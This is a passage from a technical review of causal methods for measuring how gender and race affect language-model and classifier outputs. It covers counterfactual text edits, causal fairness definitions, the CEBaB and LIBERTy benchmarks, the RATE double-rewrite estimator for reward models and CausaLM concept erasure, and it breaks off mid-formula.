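A language model receives only text, so whatever gender or race is, anyone with access to the model can replace "Nancy" with "Daniel" and run it on both versions. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* makes the same distinction for human employers, where the effect of changing a name on a résumé is well defined and the effect of race itself is less so. Weinberger calls features like names *signals* of race and argues that researchers can vary a signal as if they were varying race.

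This reply shows that the 15-point drop is real regardless of who is right about categories, because editing one biography changes neither the meaning of nursing or gender in society nor the model's weights. The constructivist objection does threaten the label "the effect of gender" and the inference that a model with no such effect does not discriminate.

Mossé and colleagues doubt that the signal reply fully answers the objection. To avoid it completely, Weinberger would have to treat every feature associated with race as a signal of race and none as part of race. They also cite evidence that a name can change how people interpret everything else on the page, including the applicant's university and home town. In a language model, this would appear as an interaction between the name and those other details, and an auditor could look for it by pairing each name with each university.

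Mossé and colleagues' solution is to put race and its components in separate causal models. If a bird pecks at anything red, it makes sense to say that an object's redness caused the pecking, even though nobody can make an object red without making it a particular shade, such as crimson or scarlet. "Red" works as a cause because every change from a shade of red to a shade of blue has the same effect on the bird. They call this *causal consistency*. Race could be a cause in the same way, as an abstraction from features such as name, ancestry and education. Modularity then has to hold within each model but not between race and its components.

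Whether race behaves like "red" is largely an empirical question. If changing the name lowers an applicant's score by 3 points and changing the university lowers it by 12, race has no single effect on the score, and the analyst has to choose how to combine the two effects.

Leavitt questions an assumption that both Sen and Wasow and their critics share, which is that an effect of race must hold all else equal. Let $y_i(z, v)$ be the response of decision-maker *i* to a file with race *z* and other features *v*. A race effect is

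$$y_i(1, v) - y_i(0, v')$$

and nothing in the definition requires *v* and $v'$ to be the same. In the *all-else-equal effect*, the other features have the same distribution for both races. In the *within-race effect*, each race keeps its own distribution.

Here is an example with made-up numbers, based on Leavitt's case of a prosecutor who reads arrest files. Suppose that, whatever the arrestee's race, prosecutors charge 60% of people arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, and 40% of those arrested on Manhattan's wealthy Upper East Side. The all-else-equal effect of race is then zero. If 80% of the files with a Black arrestee and 20% of those with a white one come from Brownsville, prosecutors charge 56% of the Black arrestees and 44% of the white ones, so the within-race effect is 12 percentage points. Both effects are causal, because the experimenter randomly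 assigns each prosecutor a file.

The prosecutors would produce the same 12 points if someone blacked out race in every file. People who think that discrimination means responding to race itself will attribute those points to location, while people who think that living in places like Brownsville is part of what it means to be Black in New York will attribute them to race. Leavitt argues that they disagree about what a racial category is, and that statistics does not determine which answer is right. The choice can also change the results on real data. In a reanalysis of an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, Leavitt found a preference for Hispanic candidates among Hispanic voters under the within-race effect, but not under the all-else-equal effect.

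For the biographies, the within-race effect would compare typical women's biographies with typical men's. This avoids guessing how Nancy would have lived as a man, but it includes every difference between the two groups, whether or not gender caused it.

### Fairness definitions that use the graph

Several definitions of algorithmic fairness turn a choice about what to vary into a condition on a causal graph. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor fair if a person's chance of getting any prediction *y* would be the same in every alternative group $a'$:

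$$P\big(\hat{Y}(a') = y \mid x, a\big) = P\big(\hat{Y}(a) = y \mid x, a\big)$$

Here *a* is the person's actual value of the sensitive attribute *A*, *x* is the value of their other observed features *X*, and $\hat{Y}(a')$ is the prediction they would have received in group $a'$. As with any counterfactual, checking whether the definition holds means inferring the person's background factors *U*, changing *A* and recomputing the rest. This corresponds to the third edit of Nancy's biography. Kasirzadeh and Smart describe the definition as keeping everything else about the person the same, but Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what does not causally depend on *A*. This leaves open how anyone knows what depends on *A*.

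A well-known example involves car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. Let *A* be 1 for that group and 0 for others, and let *U* be aggressiveness. Suppose the preference for red is *X* = 2*A* + *U* and the expected cost of accidents is 3*U*. If two drivers both have *U* = 4, the one in the group has *X* = 6 and the other has *X* = 4. An insurer that sets prices by *X* alone will charge the first driver more. If it also uses race and charges 3*X* − 6*A*, both pay 12. Removing race from the inputs makes the prices unfair in this example, because the insurer needs race to correct for its influence on *X*.

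A simple way to satisfy the definition is to use only inputs that the attribute does not affect. This is hard with text because gender may have influenced almost every sentence of a biography. The alternative is to infer Nancy's background factors from what she has done, which requires a causal model of her career that nobody can check.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, let the analyst label variables instead. A *resolving variable* is one that the attribute influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". A *proxy* is a variable downstream of the attribute, such as a name, that the analyst thinks should not affect the prediction. A predictor *R* has no proxy discrimination if setting the proxy *P* to any two values gives the same distribution:

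$$P(R \mid do(P = p)) = P(R \mid do(P = p'))$$

The labels support two default rules. A sceptic objects to every path from gender to the prediction unless it passes through a resolving variable. A benevolent analyst, in the terms of Kilbertus and colleagues, accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy. Suppose the name is labelled a proxy and nursing experience a resolving variable, but the word "compassionate", which women's biographies use more often, has no label. Only the sceptic will object if this word affects the prediction.

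Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that one cannot always tell from the observed data whether a predictor depends on gender through an unacceptable path, even when the resolving variables are known. Two graphs can produce the same data even though only one of them contains an unacceptable path.

*Path-specific fairness* lets the analyst judge each path separately. Under the definition in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), the analyst lists the unfair paths, changes the attribute along those paths only, and checks whether the decision changes. If the list contains every path, this can become counterfactual fairness. A recanting witness, such as the career gap in the earlier résumé example, can make the check impossible with data about people.

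*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) uses a coarser graph with four sets of variables: the attribute, the outcome, the mediators between them, and confounders that the attribute does not affect. This divides a gap between groups of people into a direct effect, an indirect effect and a *spurious effect*, which comes from the confounders. For example, a tool that Florida courts used to predict reoffending was 9 percentage points more likely to classify non-white people as high-risk. If non-white defendants happened to be younger and the tool gave younger people higher scores, some of the gap would be spurious. The edits to Nancy's biography cannot measure a spurious effect because they change only gender and its consequences.

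### Who decides which paths are acceptable

Graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s are the standard test case. Women were admitted at about the same rate as men within departments, but at a lower rate overall because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with a simple model. Half of the women and 70% of the men apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants. The rest apply to arts and humanities departments, which admit 10%. Neither kind of department takes gender into account. The university admits 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10% = 59% of men and 45% of women. The direct effect of gender is zero, and the whole 14-point gap is an indirect effect through the choice of department.

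Whether the gap is unfair depends on what we think of applicants' choice of department. Kusner and colleagues judge the gap acceptable if applicants chose freely. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the pattern of who applies to mathematics is what should concern us. Both can accept the same causal graph and the same numbers. An analyst can label the path through departments fair or unfair, but can't determine which it is from the graph. Niki Kilbertus, in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), calls such labels "deliberate judgment calls".

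Similar choices arise in law. Plečko and Bareinboim connect the direct effect to *disparate treatment*, the American legal doctrine against using a protected attribute in a decision. *Disparate impact* is broader and can cover indirect and spurious effects, but the *business necessity* exception lets employers use job-relevant variables even if they correlate with the attribute. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) reports an experiment that varied which variables counted as a business necessity. With none, the adjusted predictions came closest to equal average outcomes for both groups. Allowing more variables brought them closer to *predictive parity*, where a given prediction means the same thing for both groups. The choice of permitted paths therefore determines which statistical standard of fairness a model can meet.

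Judges can also disagree about what to hold fixed. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that had fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman who was attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and concluded that the firing was sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman who was attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both sides changed the employee's sex and held sexual attraction fixed, but the majority described that attraction as attraction to men and the dissenters described it as attraction to the same sex.

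Mossé and colleagues give a similar example for experiments. Suppose a male and a female actor with equal qualifications go to job interviews, both wearing skirts and makeup. The experimenter has held clothing fixed, but few people would call this a fair test of whether the employer treats men and women equally.

### Why deleting the markers does not hide gender

Employers sometimes hope to avoid these questions by removing names and pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on 397,340 biographies from 28 occupations. They trained three kinds of classifier on the biographies with and without first names, pronouns such as "she" and "his", and titles such as "Mr".

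For each occupation, the gap was the share of women whom the classifier labelled correctly minus the share of men. If it recognised 90% of female nurses and 80% of male nurses, the gap would be 10 points. With names and pronouns in the text, these gaps had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.86 with the share of women in the occupation, so classifiers tended to recognise women best in occupations where women were common. Without them, the gaps were smaller, but the correlation was still 0.71 to 0.74.

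Such gaps can make an imbalance worse. If women are 15% of surgeons, and a recruiter's classifier recognises 60% of the female surgeons and 75% of the male ones, women will be only about 12% of the surgeons it finds. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the deletion to an orchestra audition where a curtain hides the musicians but the jury can still hear their shoes.

Gender remains recoverable because many weak clues add up. If a biography contains ten independent expressions that are each 1.25 times as common in women's biographies as in men's, the odds that its subject is a woman rise from even to about 9 to 1. None of the ten would look suspicious to someone checking the text by hand.

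Occupation is another clue to gender. *TaCo* (2023) reports that, in the same collection of biographies, occupation alone can predict gender with at least 62% accuracy. A classifier that identifies every occupation correctly therefore also reveals some information about gender, and hiding gender completely would mean hiding the occupation that the classifier is supposed to predict.

Researchers have since looked for gender in other kinds of text, with mixed evidence. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in 8,992 letters for applicants to a medical residency and changed all male terms to female ones. Classifiers still predicted the applicants' gender with up to 68% accuracy, but 69% of the letters were for men, so always guessing "man" would have worked about as well. Better evidence that the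 edited letters still carried signs of gender is that accuracy fell by up to 5.5% when they removed the remaining words that most strongly indicated it. Words such as "emotional" and "humanitarian" were more common in letters for women.

The leakage was clearer in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), a study of German résumés written by language models. After the researchers removed identifying details and made the language gender-neutral, classifiers could still predict gender with 83% accuracy for ChatGPT's résumés, 88% for Gemini's and 67% for those of a small Qwen model. One of the most reliable signs of a woman's résumé was "Fachkraft", a neutral word for a specialist. Ethnicity was much harder to recover. These results show how language models describe men and women, and real applicants may describe themselves differently.

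As with probing classifiers, recovering gender from a text does not show that a hiring model uses gender. A gender gap that remains after names are removed could come from a penalty for words that women use more often, or from real differences in experience. Deleting gender markers blocks the same paths as changing Nancy's name and pronoun, and leaves the paths through career and wording open. An employer still has to decide which of those paths are acceptable before blocking any of them.

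## Editing the text and estimating the effect

Once an auditor has decided what should change along with a person's gender or race, a program can swap words in the text, or a person or language model can rewrite it. Each method can produce *off-target changes*, which are unintended changes to other properties of the text. The scoring model may respond to these as strongly as to the intended change.

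### Templates and word swaps

A template is a sentence with slots, such as "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTIONAL STATE]." A program fills the first slot with "my son" and then with "my daughter", keeping everything else the same. The difference between the model's two predictions is the effect of that swap. A program can generate thousands of these pairs with almost no effort.

However, the result may hold only for that template. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded templates from earlier studies while keeping their meaning, then measured gender bias again in versions of the language model RoBERTa. In sentiment analysis, 13 of the 40 reworded templates gave a different result from the original. Nine lost a statistically significant bias in favour of men, three gained one, and one switched to favouring women.

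The results varied more in a fill-in-the-blank task. With the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", the model associated 22% of positive traits more strongly with men. Changing "is" to "was" raised this to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6%. An auditor who wants a general result therefore needs many different sentences, preferably real ones.

Word swaps can be applied to real texts, with a program using a word list to change "she" to "he" and "Nancy" to "Daniel". The rest of the text stays the same, even where it no longer fits. Word lists also miss some cues to gender, such as netball among the hobbies, and can't determine whether "her" should become "his" or "him".

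Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, call rule-based swaps rigid and error-prone. They collected 98,583 passages in which annotators had changed a person's gender, race or age, and trained a model to make the same kinds of changes. In a passage about Queen Victoria, an annotator was asked to make one "her" refer to a man, and so had to write "King Victor" and change every linked pronoun. Albert remained a man, so the king in the new passage has a future husband. If a classifier's prediction changes, the cause could be the ruler's gender, the same-sex marriage or the false history.

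Smaller errors in the rewrites can also distort the estimated effect. The trained model rewrote "A black Austin Powers" as "A Asian Austin Powers", where the annotator had written "An". If a scoring model penalises bad grammar, an auditor who uses such rewrites will find what looks like a penalty for being Asian.

Qian and colleagues left words like "surgeon" and "pink" unchanged to break the stereotyped link between such words and gender. Their rewrites therefore measure the effect of explicit gender markers, but not any effect through career or wording.

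### Rewriting by people

Human editors can change a concept in a text even when no fixed list of words expresses it, such as how good the food was. For *CEBaB* (2022), Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had crowdworkers edit 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable. Each edit had to make one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or absent, and keep everything else constant. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts, including the originals.

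In a simplified example, the original review is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", with four stars. To make the review negative about the food, a worker writes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", which gets two stars. Another worker removes the mention of food, leaving "Excellent decor, but rude waiter", which gets three stars.

Five other people then labelled each aspect of every text, and five rated the whole review. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the goal, which is strong evidence that the edits made the intended changes. The labels reveal less about off-target changes, since they cover only the four aspects and would not show a change in tone or length. Many edits were also substantial. Collecting so many edits and labels is expensive, which is the main reason such datasets are rare.

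The edited pairs provide a *reference effect* for any model that reads reviews, which is the difference between its class probabilities for the edited review and for the original. Because people also rated the texts, Abraham and colleagues could compare a model's response with the human one. The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive, for people and for a BERT model trained on the reviews:

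| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

The two columns align well for food and noise, but the model gives service about 45% more weight than people do. Abraham and colleagues nonetheless describe the columns as well aligned.

The dataset is mainly for testing explanation methods, which have to estimate these effects without seeing the edited text. Suppose an edit changes a classifier's probabilities for "positive" and "negative" from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.7, so the effect is (−0.4, +0.4). A method that estimates (−0.2, +0.2) has the right direction but half the size. Its *cosine distance*, which compares directions, is 0. Its *L2 distance*, the straight-line distance between the two vectors, is 0.28, and the difference between their lengths is also 0.28.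 The average of the three is 0.19, and a perfect estimate would score 0.

Most of the established methods did worse than a simple baseline. The baseline finds another real review with the aspect labels that the edited review would have, and compares the model's prediction for it with the prediction for the original review. Only two other methods were best or joint best on any of the three distances. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the baseline was given the aspect's new value and some of the other methods were not. Several of those methods edit the model's activations instead of the text.

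### Putting the causal graph into the prompt

A language model can rewrite text far more cheaply than people can, and it can make changes that no word list covers. *BTC-SAM* (2025), for example, prompts a model to replace references to men with references to women in sentences such as one about a leader and "his followers". The model sometimes changes things it was instructed to hold fixed.

Prompts can encourage bad edits. *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (2024) gives the rewriter several examples to imitate. One changes "smash and dash kinda girl" to "smash and dash kinda masculine person", a phrase that hardly anyone would use. Another changes "she" to "they" but also misspells "committed". Rewriters can also introduce less visible changes. In an example from *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), a model successfully made a text more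 informal but also added filler phrases. These lengthened the sentences, which raised the estimated school grade needed to read the text from 9.9 to 12.6.

Gat and colleagues reduced the guesswork by deriving the prompt from a causal graph. Under this prompt, the rewriter must hold the confounders fixed and, if the auditor wants only the direct effect, the mediators too. If the auditor wants the total effect, the prompt can list the mediators and note that the change may affect them. For the total effect of a career gap on a résumé's score, the rewriter would hold gender fixed and let years of experience change.

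They tested this on *CEBaB* with five sentiment models and 24 kinds of edit, such as changing service from negative to positive. The alternative was *matching*, which looks for a similar real review that already has the desired value. The table gives the average error, calculated as in the example above, for one substitute text and for the average of ten:

| Source of the substitute text | One text | Ten texts |
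|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with a purpose-built model | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted aspect labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the desired value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting was clearly better on this test, though matching was up to 1,000 times faster. Averaging over several texts helped every method, presumably because the quirks of individual texts partly cancel out.

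Gat and colleagues also prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are *order-faithful*, meaning they rank one concept above another only if the first concept's true effect is larger. The proof requires the approximations to give the right prediction on average. A rewriter that corrects every spelling mistake violates this condition, and averaging over more texts does not fix the problem.

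### Benchmarks with a known answer

The reference effects in *CEBaB* come from people's edits, so a language model can score well by editing as people do. The *LIBERTy* datasets of Toker and colleagues replace the human edit with a *structural counterfactual*. Formulas set each concept and GPT-4o writes the text, so the researchers can change one concept, recompute the others with the same noise terms and have GPT-4o write the new text.

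GPT-4o also receives an author persona and an outline based on real texts, and both stay the same for the counterfactual text. The researchers turn off random sampling, because otherwise the second text might be an entirely different story.

One dataset consists of interviews with nurses, and the task is to predict whether they will experience violence at work. The formula for a nurse's department is

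$$D = \text{round}(0.5G + 0.4R + 0.4 + \varepsilon_D)$$

where *G* is 1 for men and 0 for women and *R* is a code for race. James, an African American nurse (*R* = 0), works in psychiatry (*D* = 2). If his noise term is 0.7, the sum is 1.6, which rounds to 2. As a woman the same nurse gets 1.1, which rounds to 1, the intensive care unit. The new interview therefore changes both the gender and the department, so it measures a total effect. It also no longer gives the nurse a name, a change that no formula calls for. Toker and colleagues count GPT-4o as part of the process that generates the data, so by their definition the counterfactual is still exact.

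The ranking from *CEBaB* reversed on these datasets. Rewriting with Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best matching method, which measured similarity using a model trained on the prediction task. Rewriting ordered pairs of effects correctly 49% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 74% for the best matching method.

Toker and colleagues explain that Gemini edits the text according to its own assumptions about how one concept affects another, which may differ from the formulas. Matched texts come from the same formulas as the reference. A newer rewriter would probably write better prose, but it still couldn't infer that being a man adds 0.5 to a nurse's department code. The result is therefore less discouraging for an auditor who wants to change only a name and its pronouns, because that edit requires little guessing. Outside a benchmark, matching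 also has the usual problem of unmeasured confounding.

They also compared four prompts on the résumé dataset. They describe the prompt that fixes confounders and mentions mediators as the best, and used it for the main experiments. But the prompt that holds every other concept fixed had a lower average error (0.54 against 0.57). This is odd, because the reference is a total effect and that prompt is meant to isolate a direct one. Gemini's edits to the mediators may have been inaccurate enough to cause more error than leaving them unchanged. The difference is small and comes from one dataset and three models.

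The résumés are also the weakest of the three datasets. Human reviewers could find or infer 84.7% of the intended concept values in them, compared with 97.9% in the interviews and 100% in the medical posts. The reviewers also judged the résumé pairs less plausible as two versions of the same person's text. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters socially sensitive details as it writes.

The same pairs show how strongly each model responds to a concept. Toker and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are markedly less sensitive to demographic concepts. On the résumés, GPT-4o responded less to gender and race than the three models trained on the data, but on the nurse interviews it responded more to race than any of the other four models.

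### Rewriting twice

Most rewriters make some off-target changes consistently, such as correcting spelling, tidying formatting or using certain phrases more often. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) removes the influence of these changes by rewriting every text twice. The method was developed for *reward models*, which score a language model's responses and guide its training, but it works for any model that turns a text into a number.

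Let *W* be 1 if a text *y* has the attribute of interest and 0 if it does not. $R(y)$ is the text's score, and $\text{Re}(y, w)$ is the text after a language model has rewritten it to have $W = w$. There are three ways to estimate the effect of *W*:

- The *naive estimator* uses no rewrites. It subtracts the average score of texts with *W* = 0 from the average score of texts with *W* = 1, so it includes every other difference between the two groups.
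- The *single-rewrite estimator* compares each original with its rewrite. For a text with *W* = 1, the difference is $R(y) - R(\text{Re}(y,0))$.
- The *double-rewrite estimator* compares the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite. For a text with *W* = 1, the difference is $R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0))$.

For a text that starts with *W* = 0, the double-rewrite difference is $R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0))$. The whole procedure, called RATE, has four steps:

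1. Rewrite each text to the opposite value of *W*, with an instruction to change nothing else.
2. Rewrite the result back to the original value.
3. Score both rewrites and subtract the score of the version with *W* = 0 from the score of the version with *W* = 1.
4. Average the differences separately for texts that began with *W* = 1 and *W* = 0, then combine the two averages in proportion to the number of texts in each group.

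The two averages in the last step separately estimate the effect on texts that had the attribute and on texts that lacked it. The calculation never uses the original text's score. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60.

Reber and colleagues illustrate the method with an attribute that shouldn't matter, which is whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to reviews that did. One began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and GPT-4o corrected the spelling although nobody had asked it to:

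| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("It wsa great…") | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite ("Great to see…") | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite ("It was great…") | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which makes a vowel appear to lower the score. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because both versions have correct spelling.

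A second review started with a consonant and had no added typos. Its scores were −5.2, −5.2 and −5.1, so its double-rewrite estimate is −0.1. GPT-4o made an off-target change here too, turning "My girlfriend" into "An ex-girlfriend". The second rewrite began "My ex-girlfriend", so both rewrites contained the change from "girlfriend" to "ex-girlfriend", and it could not affect the comparison much.

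### The two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimator is right on average under two assumptions. Let *Z* stand for properties the rewriter never changes, such as topic, and ξ for properties it may change, such as spelling.

- **The errors do not depend on the direction of the rewrite.** Whatever the rewriter does to ξ, it is equally likely to do it when adding the attribute and when removing it.
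- **The errors add to the score without interaction.** The score is a sum, $R = R_{W,Z} + R_\xi$, so a typo costs the same whether or not the text has the attribute.

For a text that began with *W* = 1, let ξ′ be the properties after the first rewrite and ξ″ those after the second. The expected difference is

$$\big[R_{W,Z}(1,Z) + E\,R_\xi(\xi'')\big] - \big[R_{W,Z}(0,Z) + E\,R_\xi(\xi')\big]$$

Under the first assumption, ξ′ and ξ″ have the same distribution, so their average contributions cancel, leaving $R_{W,Z}(1,Z) - R_{W,Z}(0,Z)$, the effect of the attribute. Reber and colleagues stress that these conditions are sufficient and that the theorem only shows the approach can work. Whether it works with a given rewriter is an empirical question.

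### The experiments and length bias

The full vowel experiment gradually increased the share of misspelled words in the reviews that started with a vowel. As the share rose, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero throughout.

Another experiment measured the effect of a review's length on a sentiment classifier, which should be close to zero. The researchers selected several samples of about 9,000 reviews, ranging from one where half of the positive reviews were long to one where all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. The naive estimate changed greatly with the selection. The single-rewrite estimate stayed small but drifted downwards, while the double-rewrite estimate hardly moved. A third experiment measured the effect of helpfulness, which should be real, as the researchers increased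 its correlation with complexity. The naive estimate grew, but both rewrite estimates remained nearly constant.

These results are good evidence against the naive estimator but weaker evidence that double rewriting works in general. GPT-4o makes the same error, correcting typos, when it rewrites in either direction, and the first assumption requires this.

Reber and colleagues then applied the method to leading reward models, which many researchers believe favour long answers. They found that the naive estimates of the effect of length were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates, and they suggest that *length bias* may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. One reward model, from the company NCSOFT, was designed to correct several biases of an earlier one, including length bias. Its improvement was smaller by the double-rewrite estimate than it had seemed, and the model may have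 begun to penalise complexity.

One of their sample texts shows how the confusion can arise. A short answer about video games, written without capital letters, scored 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, and when GPT-4o shortened that version, the score was 0.147. The estimated effect of length is 0.038 points with the single rewrite but only 0.007 with the double rewrite. Most of the gain apparently came from GPT-4o's tidier writing.

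Later work has not settled the question. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still lists a preference for long answers, regardless of helpfulness, among the biases to remove. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) measures sensitivity to length by plotting average reward against response length. This naive comparison can't distinguish a reward for length from a reward for whatever else the longer answers contain.

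Imperfect rewrites can still be useful for training. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, call ideal counterfactual texts intractable and use a language model's approximations instead. They trained reward models on pairs in which the rewriter had improved or worsened one quality, such as factual accuracy, along with pairs that should tie because neither answer fits the question. Average accuracy on a standard test rose by up to 5.4%. Training can probably work despite some bad pairs, but an effect estimate will be wrong if all the unintended changes shift the score in the same direction.

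### Where double rewriting fails

The first assumption is doubtful for gender and race, because a rewriter may add stereotypes in one direction only. Suppose a scoring model takes off 3 points for a woman's name, so a résumé with some typos scores 70 under a man's name and 67 under a woman's. The rewriter always corrects the typos, which adds 4 points. When it rewrites the résumé for a woman, it also adds words like "compassionate" and "supportive", which lower the score by 2 points, and it takes them out again when it rewrites the résumé for a man.

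| Original | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 70 | 69 (woman) | 74 (man) | −1 | −5 |
| Woman | 67 | 74 (man) | 69 (woman) | −7 | −5 |

The double-rewrite estimate is wrong by 2 points in both rows, so comparing the rows doesn't reveal the error. With equal numbers of men and women, the single-rewrite estimate averages −4, so the second rewrite has made the estimate less accurate. An auditor who wants the total effect of gender might include changes in wording, but those changes should reflect how women actually write, not the rewriter's assumptions about it.

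The assumption can also fail when an attribute doesn't apply to a text. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a neutral question about folding clothes from one dataset to make it positive, then rewrite that version to make it negative. The result was a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues therefore used only datasets where the attribute was well defined. A résumé with no sign of the applicant's race has the same problem, because the rewriter has to add one.

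The second assumption fails if the size of the effect depends on how polished the text is. Suppose a woman's name lowers the score by 3 points on a polished résumé and by 6 on a sloppy one, and half of the submitted résumés are sloppy. The true average effect is −4.5, but the rewriter polishes every résumé, so the double-rewrite estimate is −3, which is correct for résumés edited by a language model but not for the ones people submitted.

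### Checking the edits

*Round-trip scores* are an easy first check on whether a rewriter changes only the intended attribute. If so, a second rewrite that restores the attribute would score the same as the original. On a dataset of chatbot conversations, Reber and colleagues found that scores shifted noticeably after two rewrites for sentiment, so relying on a single rewrite would not have been safe.

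An auditor can also use the shift to test the first assumption, provided that the originals are comparable. In the example above, the originals differ only in the name. The man's résumé gains 4 points on the round trip (70 to 74) and the woman's gains 2 (67 to 69), and the difference of 2 is exactly the error in the estimate. An auditor can create such originals by swapping the names by hand on a few résumés. If the originals differ in other ways, unequal shifts are little evidence against the assumption. In the typo example, the review with typos gained 2.0 points and the other gained 0.1, but the double-rewrite estimates were fine.

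Human reviewers can look for changes that the scores don't show. They should compare the two rewrites with each other as well as with the original, because double rewriting cancels only the changes they share. Reading a sample is usually enough to confirm that the intended attribute changed, but Reber and colleagues found it less effective for catching off-target changes. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators agreed that rewriting seldom changed the meaning of a claim but disagreed about which claims it had changed. It helps to have several reviewers for each pair and to measure simple properties automatically, such as length, spelling mistakes and reading grade.

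A *placebo edit* changes something that should have no effect, such as the first letter of a review. If the full procedure still finds an effect, the rewriter or the estimator is at fault. The single-rewrite estimator failed this test in the typo experiment. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting reward models, applies a similar idea during training by reserving one variable for whatever rewrites have in common regardless of the attribute they target. Neither approach would catch stereotypes that appear only when the rewriter changes gender, so passing a placebo test doesn't show that a rewriter is sound.

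Using several rewriters helps with this. If rewrites from two models give estimates of about −3 and those from a third give −7, the auditor should read the third model's rewrites closely. Agreement is less informative, because models trained on similar text may share stereotypes.

The edits don't have to be perfect. *VoirDire* (2026) combines scores from several language-model judges and uses rewrites to find the patterns in those scores that respond to irrelevant attributes. It proves that the error in the recovered pattern is at most $2\rho/\lambda$, where ρ is the size of the disturbance from imperfect rewrites and noise, and λ is the strength of the intended signal. If the disturbance is a twentieth of the signal, the error is at most 0.1 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The same off-target change is therefore more serious when the effect under study is small.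 A 2-point error can account for most of a 3-point effect but only a small part of a 30-point one.

The estimate also needs a confidence interval. Suppose the average difference between the paired rewrites is −3 points and the differences have a standard deviation of 10. With 100 résumés, the 95% interval runs from about −5 to −1, and with 25 it runs from about −7 to +1. If the auditor rewrites each of 100 résumés five times, the sample size is still 100, so the auditor should average the results for each résumé before calculating the interval. The interval accounts only for chance variation, so with enough résumés, the rewriter that added stereotypes would give a narrow interval around −5 that excludes the true effect of −3.

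## Removing an attribute from the model's representation

Some concepts, such as writing style, are hard to change in a text. Style runs through every sentence of a doctor's note, and replacing long words with short ones could also change the medical content. Researchers can instead change the model's representation of the text, which is the set of numbers the model computes from it. They can remove the concept from the representation, which is called *erasure*, or move the representation to where it would be if the concept had another value. Both methods produce a *counterfactual representation*. They require access to the inside of the model, so an auditor can't use them on a commercial service that returns only answers.

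### How CausaLM makes a model forget

Feder and colleagues built CausaLM around BERT, a language model from 2018 whose representations other classifiers take as input. BERT originally learned by guessing hidden words and by judging whether one sentence follows another. To measure how gender affects a classifier that predicts a person's mood, CausaLM goes through five steps:

1. Copy BERT and continue its original training on texts from the mood task.
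2. Attach a small classifier that learns to predict gender from the representation, and adjust BERT's weights so that this classifier fails.
3. Attach another small classifier that predicts a *control concept*, such as race, and adjust BERT's weights so that this one succeeds.
4. Train one mood classifier on the original BERT's representations and another on those of the altered copy.
5. Run both mood classifiers on the same test sentences and compare their probabilities.

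The second and third steps happen together with the first. The altered copy of BERT minimises

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + L_{\text{sentences}} + L_{\text{control}} - \lambda L_{\text{treated}}$$

where each *L* measures the errors on one task and λ sets the strength of the forgetting (1 in the experiments). The minus sign rewards BERT when the gender classifier makes mistakes. In practice, a *gradient reversal* layer passes the representation to the gender classifier unchanged, but flips the sign of the correction that travels back to BERT.

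The estimated effect is the *textual representation-based average treatment effect* (TReATE). Let $z_l(x)$ be the probability of class *l* from the original model and $z_l^C(x)$ the probability from the model that has forgotten concept *C*. For *n* test texts,

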